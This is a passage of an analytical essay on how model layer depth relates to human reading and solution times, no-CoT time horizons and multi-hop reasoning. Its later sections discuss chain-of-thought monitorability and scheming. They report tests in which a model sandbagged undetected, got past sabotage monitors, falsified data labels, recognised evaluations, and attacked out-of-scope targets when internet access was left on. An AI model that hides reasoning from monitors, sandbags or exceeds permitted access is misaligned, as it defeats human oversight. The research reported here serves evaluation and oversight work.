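Their baseline was a statistical model that used four measures from the final layer: entropy and the correct answer's probability, rank, and lead over the wrong answer. They added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support the models with and without it. In many cases the added measure improved the prediction. This was also true when the baseline used a middle layer, and for the image models.

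The paper gives no average figure for the improvement, and its charts show a wide spread. Many of the measures explained almost none of the variation in human behaviour when used alone. The text tasks allowed about 4,000 combinations (14 layer-by-layer measures, 18 language models and 16 human measures), so some would look good by chance. The human data on capitals also covered only the 42 questions with a tempting wrong answer, so they can't show whether people and models slow down on the same questions in a set where only some have one.

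Measures from larger models tended to explain more of the variation in human accuracy and response time for recognising capitals and judging arguments. They explained less for sorting animals, and the benefit of size levelled off for recalling capitals. A depth rating meant to match human difficulty would therefore need a different model for each task, and choosing each model would require collecting human data first.

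Hu and colleagues suggest that measures like these could help evaluators estimate how much processing a model needs to answer a question. Their results make this worth trying, but evaluators would need to know the effect size on new questions before using the measures to rate difficulty, and this study doesn't provide it.

### Surprisal at different layers

Reading experiments provide much more data, because every word has its own reading time. People slow down on words they don't expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

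surprisal = −log p(word, given the preceding text)

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, one with 5% has 3, and one with 1 in 22,000 has 10. Psychologists usually take these probabilities from a language model's final layer, but the logit lens and the tuned lens can provide them for every layer.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this with 30 open models and compared each layer's surprisal with several human measures. Some of these are fast, such as how long the eyes rest on a word before moving on, or how soon a reader presses a button for the next word. Others reflect slower processing, such as the Maze task, in which people choose which of two words can continue the sentence, and the N400, a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds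 after a word appears.

The table shows how much predictions improved with surprisal computed from different parts of the network using the logit lens. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Text | Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Button presses | 9.85 | 8.44 | 2.67 |
| Natural Stories | Maze task | 1.18 | 5.69 | 23.77 |
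| ZuCo | Gaze | 38.10 | 35.59 | 15.94 |
| ZuCo | N400 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| UCL | Gaze | 22.11 | 22.83 | 6.53 |
| UCL | N400 | 56.86 | 22.77 | 22.58 |

Early layers generally fit the fast measures better, and later layers fit the slow ones better. The contrast is clearest in Natural Stories, where the text was the same for both measures. The N400 data from UCL are an exception with the logit lens, but not with the tuned lens, where the last fifth of the layers fits them best. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the lens.

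Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers match the durations of quick glances at words because those layers use less context, not because a quick glance corresponds to a few layers of computation. Surprisal from early layers resembled that of a simple model that uses only the previous word. Readers with limited working memory may also rely mainly on nearby words. If so, their reading times would match early layers even if the reader and the model did not go through a similar number of steps.

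Earlier studies found that larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that this happens mainly when the final layer is used. At their best internal layer, larger models usually did as well as smaller ones or better, although not for Maze times in Natural Stories. Larger models have an advantage in this comparison because they have more layers to choose from. But in the reading-time datasets the researchers checked, typically about 80% of a large model's internal layers beat the best final layer in the same model family, so the result doesn't depend on a single layer.

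### Resolution depth

Choosing one layer for a whole dataset doesn't give each word its own depth. *The Depth of a Prediction* therefore defines a word's resolution depth as the average position in the network at which its surprisal changes, giving more weight to larger changes:

resolution depth = Σ v_i · |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Here s_i is the word's surprisal after layer i, and s_0 is its surprisal before the first layer. The position v_i = (i − ½) / L is the midpoint of layer i in a network with L layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is also called the centroid of the change.

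Take two words in a four-layer model:

| | Before layer 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Late word | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.70 |

The midpoints of the four layers are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The early word's surprisal falls by 6 in the first layer and 1 in the second, so its resolution depth is (6 · 0.125 + 1 · 0.375) / 7 = 0.16. The late word's surprisal falls by 1 in the second layer and 3 in each of the last two, so its resolution depth is (1 · 0.375 + 3 · 0.625 + 3 · 0.875) / 7 = 0.70. Surprisal starts at 10 and ends at 3 for both words, so the final layer's surprisal does not show this difference.

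The study used eight collections of English reading times, six from eye tracking and two from button presses, with 81,957 words in total. The researchers used the tuned lens to read the layers of ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted reading times for texts left out of the fitting, first with a baseline and then with the resolution depth of each word and the word before it added. The baseline included word length, frequency, final surprisal, entropy, the total amount of change across layers, and surprisal from the best single layer.

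Resolution depth improved predictions of reading time by 0.26 millinats per word (p = 0.001). A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, so this makes each observed reading time about 0.026% more probable on average, and 10,000 of them together about 13 times more probable. Entropy, tested in a similar way, added 0.85 millinats, about three times as much. The gain from resolution depth was about 2% of the 12.05 millinats that final surprisal added to a simpler baseline.

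The pooled figure gives more weight to large collections, and the effect varied considerably across collections. For GPT-2, almost all of the gain came from one collection, OneStop, and for Pythia most of it came from Natural Stories. A random-effects analysis, which treats the eight collections as a sample of those researchers might have used, gave an average gain of 0.07 millinats (p = 0.37). For a new collection, the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.93 millinats to a gain of 1.07, so the study gives little reason to expect that adding resolution depth will improve predictions there.

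### Shuffled layers and untrained networks

Adding resolution depth can make predictions worse because the statistical model has to estimate two more coefficients. If they carry no information, fitting them to noise makes predictions on new data worse by about one nat in total. This loss is negligible when averaged over 80,000 words, but over 1,000 words it is about one millinat per word, which is larger than the effect the researchers were looking for.

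To separate the effect of depth from this penalty, they shuffled the surprisal values of all layers except the last and recalculated the resolution depth. The shuffled version also adds two coefficients and uses the same surprisal values, but loses their order. Its pooled gain was −0.016 millinats. The real version did better than the shuffled one in seven of the eight collections, with a random-effects average advantage of 0.23 millinats (p = 0.016).

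The order of the layers therefore matters, but the comparison leaves out a disadvantage that anyone using the measure would face. This makes the 0.23 figure better for judging whether the effect exists, and 0.07 better for judging whether the measure is useful.

A second control used untrained networks. Surprisal changes from layer to layer even in a network with random weights, and the way software splits words into tokens could affect these changes. If untrained networks had also predicted reading times, the effect would not have come from what the models had learned about language. The gain in predicting reading times was −0.03 millinats for four untrained networks together and 0.22 millinats for trained networks measured in the same way.

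This control used the logit lens, because tuned lenses exist only for trained models. Leaving out the first step after the input reduced the trained models' gain from 0.22 to 0.01 with the logit lens, but a gain of 0.19 remained with the tuned lens. The main result therefore depends on a lens that can predict what later layers will compute.

### Late words are not harder words

In the same study, the settling layer, the simplest depth rating, did not improve predictions of reading times (−0.004 millinats, p = 0.52), and neither did the layer with the largest single drop in surprisal. The average over all layers had a small effect.

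Among words with similar surprisal, those that resolved late were usually shorter and more frequent. In OneStop, the most common examples for the largest GPT-2 model included "and", "in", "to" and "for". These words often begin a new phrase, so they may depend more on the wider sentence than on the previous word. Predicting them could therefore take a model more layers, but this isn't the kind of difficulty that matters for a reasoning benchmark.

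*The Depth of a Prediction* considers two explanations for the slower reading. Words that need more computation might take people more time, or human expectations might not match the surprisal at any single layer, and resolution depth might help correct the estimate. One result fits the second explanation well. A word's average surprisal across all layers, which ignores their order, predicted reading times by itself, and resolution depth added only 0.10 millinats beyond it (p = 0.067). To decide between the explanations, the paper proposes experiments that vary the computation a word requires while keeping its probability the same.

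### Long dependencies

A dataset from October 2026 contains sentences close to what such an experiment would need. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, had 475 people read sentences about, for example, a violinist who leaves the stage. They kept the subject and verb the same, inserted different phrases between them, and measured how much longer people took to read the verb than when it directly followed the subject.

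To find out how much of this slowdown surprisal can explain, they used a separate set of reading times to convert surprisal into milliseconds. Only four of the models they tried gave a reliable conversion. The table shows the highest prediction from any of the four:

| Inserted after "The violinist" | Observed slowdown | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| in the large orchestra | 22 ms | 1.0 ms |
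| that followed the conductor | 49 ms | 0.02 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 93 ms | 2.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 14 ms | −0.2 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 63 ms | 1.7 ms |

All the highest predictions came from a simple model that uses only five words at a time. The neural models ranked the first three sentences correctly by difficulty, but their surprisal differed far too little between those sentences. Larger models were no better. People read the verb faster after two nested clauses than after one, which is also puzzling. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers may get used to the structure within the sentence, but leave the question open.

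The study used only the models' final output, so internal depth could still capture part of the missing slowdown. But it might not, because a transformer may need no extra layers for a sentence that strains human memory. People have to remember the violinist while they read about the conductor, whereas a transformer's attention can connect the verb directly to its subject, however many words lie between them.

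### Slow for people, hard for models

Human response time can be closely related to how often models fail. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed sets of six geometric figures to people and four models. In each set, five figures followed a rule, such as containing parallel lines, and the task was to find the one that broke it. Across 37 rules, the models tended to be less accurate on those that took people longer on average, with a correlation of −0.73 between human response time and model accuracy.

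Budny and colleagues think the models cannot examine a picture step by step. People can look back and forth between the figures, while the models reason in sequence only through the text they write. A counting task supports this explanation. Models counted overlapping shapes more accurately when each had its own colour, perhaps because they could then tell the shapes apart in writing.

But the correlation of −0.73 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The models' accuracy also correlated with human accuracy (0.75), so response time may only indicate which rules are hard in general. The figures are averages over many attempts, which hides most of the variation between individual pictures. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced. Nobody examined the models' layers, and a model could fail these tasks at any internal depth.

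### From milliseconds to a difficulty scale

The link between layers and reading time is much weaker than the link Budny and colleagues found between response time and accuracy. Where the effects of resolution depth were clearest, an increase of one standard deviation in depth went with a reading time 0.2% to 1.6% longer, or about half a millisecond to five milliseconds for a word that takes 300 milliseconds. Even at the top of that range, reading times for two words four standard deviations apart in depth would differ by less than 7%.

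With an effect this small, it would take nearly 4,000 independent words for resolution depth to improve predictions more than the error from estimating two coefficients worsened them. On a benchmark with 900 questions, including depth would probably make predictions slightly worse. Depth might have a larger effect on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on words in a newspaper article, but reading times can't show whether it does. A benchmark has to separate questions that take people ten seconds from those that take ten minutes.

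## Human solution time for problems answered without written reasoning

For longer problems, researchers can measure human time in minutes instead of milliseconds. They give a model questions that take people from a few seconds to several hours, and have it answer without writing out any reasoning. They then estimate the human solution time at which the model gets half the questions right, which is called its no-chain-of-thought time horizon.

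### How to calculate a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is an update of measurements that the research organisation first published in early 2025, to find out how long a software task AI agents can complete. The same method works for models that answer immediately. For each question, researchers need the time people take, t, and how often the model succeeds. They then fit a curve:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ln h − ln t)))

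The horizon h is the human solution time at which the model answers half the questions correctly, and a sets how steeply success falls as questions take people longer. This is the item response formula with discrimination, except that ln h replaces the model's ability and ln t replaces the question's difficulty. Difficulty is therefore measured by how long people take rather than estimated from the models' right and wrong answers. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two has the same effect as going from one hour to two.

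Here are invented results for two models:

| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 94% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 67% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 33% |
| 64 minutes | 6% | 20% |

Both models have a horizon of four minutes, but the slope a is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B. Model A correctly answers 80% of questions that take people one minute, while model B reaches 80% only on questions that take people 15 seconds. The horizon is a weaker predictor of success on any single question when the curve is flatter.

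### Easy mathematics in one forward pass

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), Greenblatt (2025) used this method on easy mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would need for each problem, rather than timing people. Opus 4.5 was allowed to reason in writing when making these estimates. If all its estimates were half the true times, the real horizon would be seven minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. If it underestimated the times only for hard problems, the real doubling time would be shorter than nine months.

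A more serious concern is that Opus 4.5 was tested on the problems and also estimated how long they would take people. If it gave longer estimates for problems that were hard for it, its success rate would fall as estimated human time rose, even if people found different problems hard.

### Forty-three benchmarks

A much larger study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, followed in 2026. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other subjects. They wanted to measure how much reasoning a model could do without showing it in writing.

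The main trend uses questions with short answers, because a long answer can contain intermediate results. Some benchmarks already had human times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. All the times are for people who have a calculator, paper and a pencil, but no language model.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons doubled every 373 days. To see how much this depended on the choice of questions, Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and attempts. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 167 to 691 days. If the central trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

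The doubling time changed little when they left out any one model or added tasks with longer answers. When they analyzed subject areas separately, it ranged from 246 to 387 days. They also repeated the analysis using only questions with measured human times, which avoids the problem with Greenblatt's scale. The estimate barely moved, to 349 days, but the interval widened to 166–1,883 days. The measured times therefore agree with the main result but would also fit a doubling time of five years.

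The study's second scale needs no human times. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the researchers counted the tokens in its shortest successful chain of thought. GPT-5.5 could answer half the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This token horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571. The interval is narrower than the one for human times partly because the researchers allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

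One objection to Jung and Jung's step counts is that a model may write a long chain for a simple problem. Taking the shortest of several attempts partly answers this objection, but it works less well for hard questions. If o3-mini succeeds only once in eight attempts, the only chain available may contain many unnecessary steps. The study also dropped every question that o3-mini never solved, although the other models could rarely solve these without written reasoning.

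### The same models with written reasoning

Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with the 182 days that METR's original software tests found for agents that write out their reasoning. At these rates, horizons would grow about eightfold in three years without written reasoning and about 65-fold with it. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and the researchers conclude that most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text rather than from more reasoning in a single pass.

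METR's updated figures suggest that the recent gap is larger. Their doubling time is 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. However, the interval for the doubling time without written reasoning starts at 167 days and includes both 182 and 196 days.

The tasks also differ, since METR's agents use tools to work on software projects, while most questions in the other study have short answers. Even within one programme, the choice of tasks can change horizons a lot. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

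Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's tasks, where it could write out its reasoning and use tools, compared with 3.5 minutes on Greenblatt's problems, where it could do neither. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 90-fold gap is so large that writing and tools probably account for some of it. The model used the same number of layers to compute each token in both tests.

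### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was almost too good for these benchmarks to measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer questions gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve was very flat (*a* was about 0.28). It implies that Astra would solve a third of the problems that take people 32 hours without writing out any reasoning, which is hard to believe.

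The set has too few long problems to show where Astra starts to fail, so the post adds ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumes Astra would get all of them wrong. This lowers the horizon from 150 minutes to 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved, instead of adding imaginary ones, gives 9 minutes. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

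It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail on very long problems, but the data don't show how many of these imaginary problems to add. Varying their number and length moves the central estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The 80% horizon changes much less, from about one minute without the imaginary problems to a minute and a half with them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate measurement by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On competition mathematics, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which could have inflated its result.

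These estimates all exceed the seven minutes that Ward and colleagues projected for 2028. Some of the increase on their benchmarks may come from a new prompt, which told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and should not plan or check anything. According to the post, this prompt helped draw out answers without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may fail such a test because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use it. Horizons for two models are therefore fully comparable only if the researchers have looked equally hard for a prompt that works.

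### Human minutes and layers

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers on every question, so the horizon shows which problems a model can solve within a fixed depth, but not how many layers each answer depended on. None of these studies examined the models' internal states.

Horizons have also grown much faster than the depth available, so there is no fixed number of layers per minute of human solution time. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary models to double every three to four years. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 373 days will grow 8- to 15-fold. Astra's horizon in mathematics was nearly nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, while Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra could plausibly be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models.

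Extra depth may still have been important. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers needed only about five more layers to track twice as many shuffles. If human solution time rose in proportion to the number of shuffles, adding about five layers a year would be enough to double the horizon annually on problems of this kind.

The token horizon leads to a similar conclusion. If all 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens were necessary steps, each depending on the one before and taking at least one layer, GPT-5.5 would need at least 1,500 layers to complete them in one pass. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.5's layer count, but it's very unlikely to be near 1,500. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. So either many of the tokens are unnecessary, or GPT-5.5 gets the answer in some other way.

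### Recall, parallel work and better use of layers

Apart from reasoning, the simplest way for a model to answer a question is to remember the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, but argue that enough of them require reasoning for the horizon to track reasoning well, though imperfectly.

If a model has memorised the answer to a problem, its success shouldn't depend on how long the problem takes people. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on well-known collections of competition problems, including past AIME papers. It got 80% to 90% right without written reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. A success rate that falls steadily as human solution time rises is therefore some evidence against memorisation.

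A model can have memorized part of the solution to a problem that wasn't in its training data. Suppose the question is how many diagonals a 12-sided polygon has. One person might draw the polygon and count for several minutes. Someone who remembers the formula n(n − 3)/2 needs a few seconds to get 54, and someone who has seen the number in a table needs no calculation. These three methods differ in time and depth, and if a study records only the average human time, researchers can't tell from it which method the model used.

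A person may also take a long time because a problem contains many small tasks that a model can do in parallel. Someone might need three minutes to do 40 separate sums, and the same time to do 40 calculations that each use the previous result. Both problems would get the same rating on a scale of human time, although the second might require far more depth.

One benchmark in the Astra test asks the model to spot sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. Astra's horizon on it was 2.6 hours, probably because people have to read the records line by line. Extra positions can also raise scores by themselves, for example when the prompt repeats the problem, although they add no layers.

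A newer model may make better use of the same number of layers. In the informal experiment with moves of a triangle, only one of the two successful eight-layer models worked step by step. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its chain of thought within one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this could lengthen the horizon without adding to the available depth.

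Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 gives some idea of how much these explanations matter. Astra's accuracy was 8 and 9 percentage points higher on two benchmarks of British A-level exam questions, which depend partly on knowledge. The gains were much larger on causal reasoning, from 44% to 100%, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 28% to 92%. Better factual recall alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. The post describes the tasks with the largest gains as requiring serial reasoning, but a model that did more computation in parallel, or used its layers better, could have improved in the same way.

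The results for chains of lookups don't settle this either. Astra solved every question in a benchmark with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 solved 63%. But a perfect score is compatible with very little depth, because a transformer needs only five layers for ten hops, by the formula that Sanford and colleagues proved for their version of the task.

### Success on long problems and failure on short ones

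A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. The table shows some of the separate results for Astra. The horizons are uncertain. The sabotage percentages are the share of sabotage the models detected when false alarms were limited to 1.5%.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
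| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual patterns) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |

Astra's horizon is nearly 100 times as long in mathematics as in KenKen, although it has the same layers available for both. In KenKen and sudoku, each number has to fit with several others at once, so relational complexity might explain the poor results just as well as a lack of depth, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which is responsible.

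The gap between human solution time and model accuracy was especially clear in questions that combine facts from memory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives this example: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Someone who knows both facts can answer in seconds. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-hop questions right, and 34% of questions with three hops. Claude Opus 4 got only 31% of the two-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse, although it could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people 3.5 minutes.

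The question requires only two lookups, so a simple shortage of layers can't explain these failures. One possible explanation is that the lookups must happen in order. A model has to work out Tesla's age at death before it can look up element 86. If it recalls the age in a later layer but stores facts about elements mainly in its early layers, it has the age too late to look up the element, however many layers remain.

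How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts in a single pass, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Both kinds of question require the same two steps, so a rating based on required depth would treat them as equally hard.

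Newer models have narrowed this gap. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at combining facts without written reasoning, though it still fails at some kinds of question. Human time would have predicted the earlier models' failures poorly, because people answer these questions so quickly. The number of hops would have predicted failures better within this type of question, where Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by almost half from two hops to three. But it would also have rated a two-hop question as easier than many mathematics problems that Opus 4.5 could solve.

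## Use in tests for multi-step reasoning and scheming

A test for multi-step reasoning has to show whether a model can combine facts, and a correct answer alone doesn't show this. One example is the question "Which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the composer whose name Warsaw's airport bears?" A model can answer it in three steps: the composer is Chopin, "Chopin" has six letters, and element 6 is carbon. But if the question and its answer were in the training data, the model may have memorized "carbon" and may give that answer without first identifying Chopin.

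### Swapping Chopin for Liszt

Budapest's airport is named after another composer, Liszt. "Liszt" has five letters, so the answer to the same question about Budapest is boron. Researchers can use this difference to check how a model gets its answer. They give it the Warsaw question and, partway through the layers, replace its internal representation of Chopin with one of Liszt. In another run, they replace its representation of six with one of seven, which should change the answer to nitrogen.

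Here are invented results for two models with 60 layers:

| | Step-by-step model | Memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the Warsaw question | carbon | carbon |
| Layer where the answer settles | 40 | 40 |
| Answer after swapping Chopin for Liszt | boron | carbon |
| Answer after swapping six for seven | nitrogen | carbon |

Both models answer correctly and settle at layer 40, so neither accuracy nor the settling layer distinguishes them. Only the swaps show that one model's answer depends on the composer and the number of letters. Even if the settling layers differed, the difference could be misleading, because a memorised answer can settle late, just as GPT-2 needed nearly all its layers to repeat the word "plasma", and a model that merges several steps in parallel can settle early.

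Layer numbers are more useful for checking the order of the steps, since swapping the composer should take effect at an earlier layer than swapping the number.

A successful swap is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, as when replacing Texas with California changed the answer to the Dallas question. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the answer or the researchers may have changed the wrong part of its internal state. Anthropic's swaps worked on 70% of questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the other 30% may also have involved an intermediate step. Benchmark designers can therefore use swaps to confirm that a question tests several steps, but one failed swap isn't enough reason to discard a question.

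An easier check is to change the text and ask about Budapest instead, since nobody has to look at the model's internal states. A model that has memorised only the Warsaw question will probably get the new question wrong. Swaps are most useful for old public benchmarks, where a model may have seen most of the obvious variants too.

### Adding one step at a time

In September 2026, Subramani wrote new questions of this kind for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had to give the answer as their very first token, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. One group of questions asked about an airport that bears an inventor's name. They all had the same answer, but each described the city less directly than the one before:

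| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop from 62% to 20%. The extra step is a better explanation, although it also makes the question longer. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so other questions with the same number of steps could give quite different results.

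Subramani thinks Astra could have answered some of the questions without taking every step, but that this is unlikely for most of them. Only OpenAI can check this with swaps, because outside researchers can't access Astra's internal states. For choosing test questions, though, the number of steps in the text already predicts Astra's failures within this group. A depth measurement would have to predict them better than the step count does to be worth the effort.

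### The argument about scheming

The limit on how much a model can work out in one pass might also help people detect scheming. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Covert plans that could do serious harm take many steps of reasoning, each depending on the one before.
2. A model can take only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass.
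3. Longer plans therefore have to go through the chain of thought.
4. People, or software that monitors the model, can read them there.

The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory, because a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through written text.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. Only the necessity argument involves depth, since a model may write out its reasoning even on an easy task because it learned to do so in training. This habit still helps a monitor catch misbehaviour, but a model could lose it, or override it if it had a reason to hide something.

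Even where the argument holds, it guarantees very little text. Suppose a plan takes 200 dependent steps and the model has 60 layers. If each step takes at least one layer, the model needs at least four forward passes, so at least three written tokens must carry results from one pass to the next, and nobody could read a plan from three tokens. Real models seem to need many layers for some steps, which would force them to write more, but the argument does not determine how much more.

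### How many steps does a covert plan need?

Nobody knows how many steps scheming takes. Korbak and colleagues think planning ahead and avoiding detection will often take difficult reasoning, such as when a model tries to copy itself out of a company's control. But they call it an open question whether the most serious harms need such reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. For example, an AI system that approves payments could do a lot of damage with one bad approval.

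Subramani guesses how many hops of reasoning different kinds of scheming would take. Simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, might take between zero and three. Sandbagging that people can't detect even with many different techniques might take a moderate to high number, and escaping or taking over would take a lot. If these guesses are right, Astra already has enough depth for the simplest case, since it answered the three-step airport question correctly every time.

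A model can also learn a plan during training rather than work it out when needed. Training adjusts a model a huge number of times, so the model can learn to apply in one step a strategy that would take many steps to invent. People do the same when they learn a chess opening instead of calculating it at the board. Sheffield and colleagues raise a related concern about distillation, where a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might learn skills it could not have developed by itself.

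Parallel computation also reduces the depth of computation that planning requires, if a model can merge a plan's steps in pairs. Some kinds of planning probably don't allow this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. But their reasoning is about ever-larger planning problems, and a short plan in a familiar setting could still fit within the available depth.

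### What the written reasoning leaves out

A long plan might appear in the chain of thought in a form that nobody recognises. Korbak and colleagues say the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model. They add that a model could in principle use words with meanings people can't decode, but they think that in practice models mostly use words as people do, because models first learned language from human text.

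OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it sees, and found examples where the written reasoning left out part of what caused the answer. In one set of health questions, the researchers made a controlled change to the prompt that shifted Astra's answers. The written reasoning gave a different, sensible justification, which made the influence of the change hard to detect.

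Monitorability declined mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. These often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. This fits the argument about necessity fairly well, because a model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. It could also mean that Astra has less of a habit of writing out its reasoning. OpenAI thinks both the need and the habit have declined.

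### Ability and inclination

A model that can scheme won't necessarily do so, and a model inclined to scheme may be bad at it. Depth is relevant only to ability. The Astra system card contains tests of both, including some by two outside organisations, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute:

| Test | What it measures | Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions about its own chain of thought | Ability | 60.9% | 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
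| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested (Apollo) | Situational awareness | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo) | Inclination | 0.17% | 36% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | Inclination | 0.063% | 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

In the first test, models must solve ordinary benchmark questions while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The percentages are for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Such an instruction is harmless, but a model that can control its written reasoning might also be able to hide something from a monitor.

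OpenAI tested this more directly by instructing Astra to sandbag or to carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Astra sandbagged undetected and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage. But in one sabotage test, a monitor designed for the task caught nearly every attempt when it could see Astra's reasoning and actions. These tests measure ability, because the researchers told the model what to do.

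Astra showed less inclination to misbehave than the earlier models, but this may be because it recognised the tests. Apollo had only three days for testing and warns that the low rates of misbehaviour it found aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. When OpenAI left out every simulated coding task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't rule out that Astra recognised a test without mentioning it. Counting such mentions becomes less informative as models can do more without writing.

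The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts when the rules didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited using it. Astra needed the same abilities in both cases, so a depth rating would not have predicted the difference.

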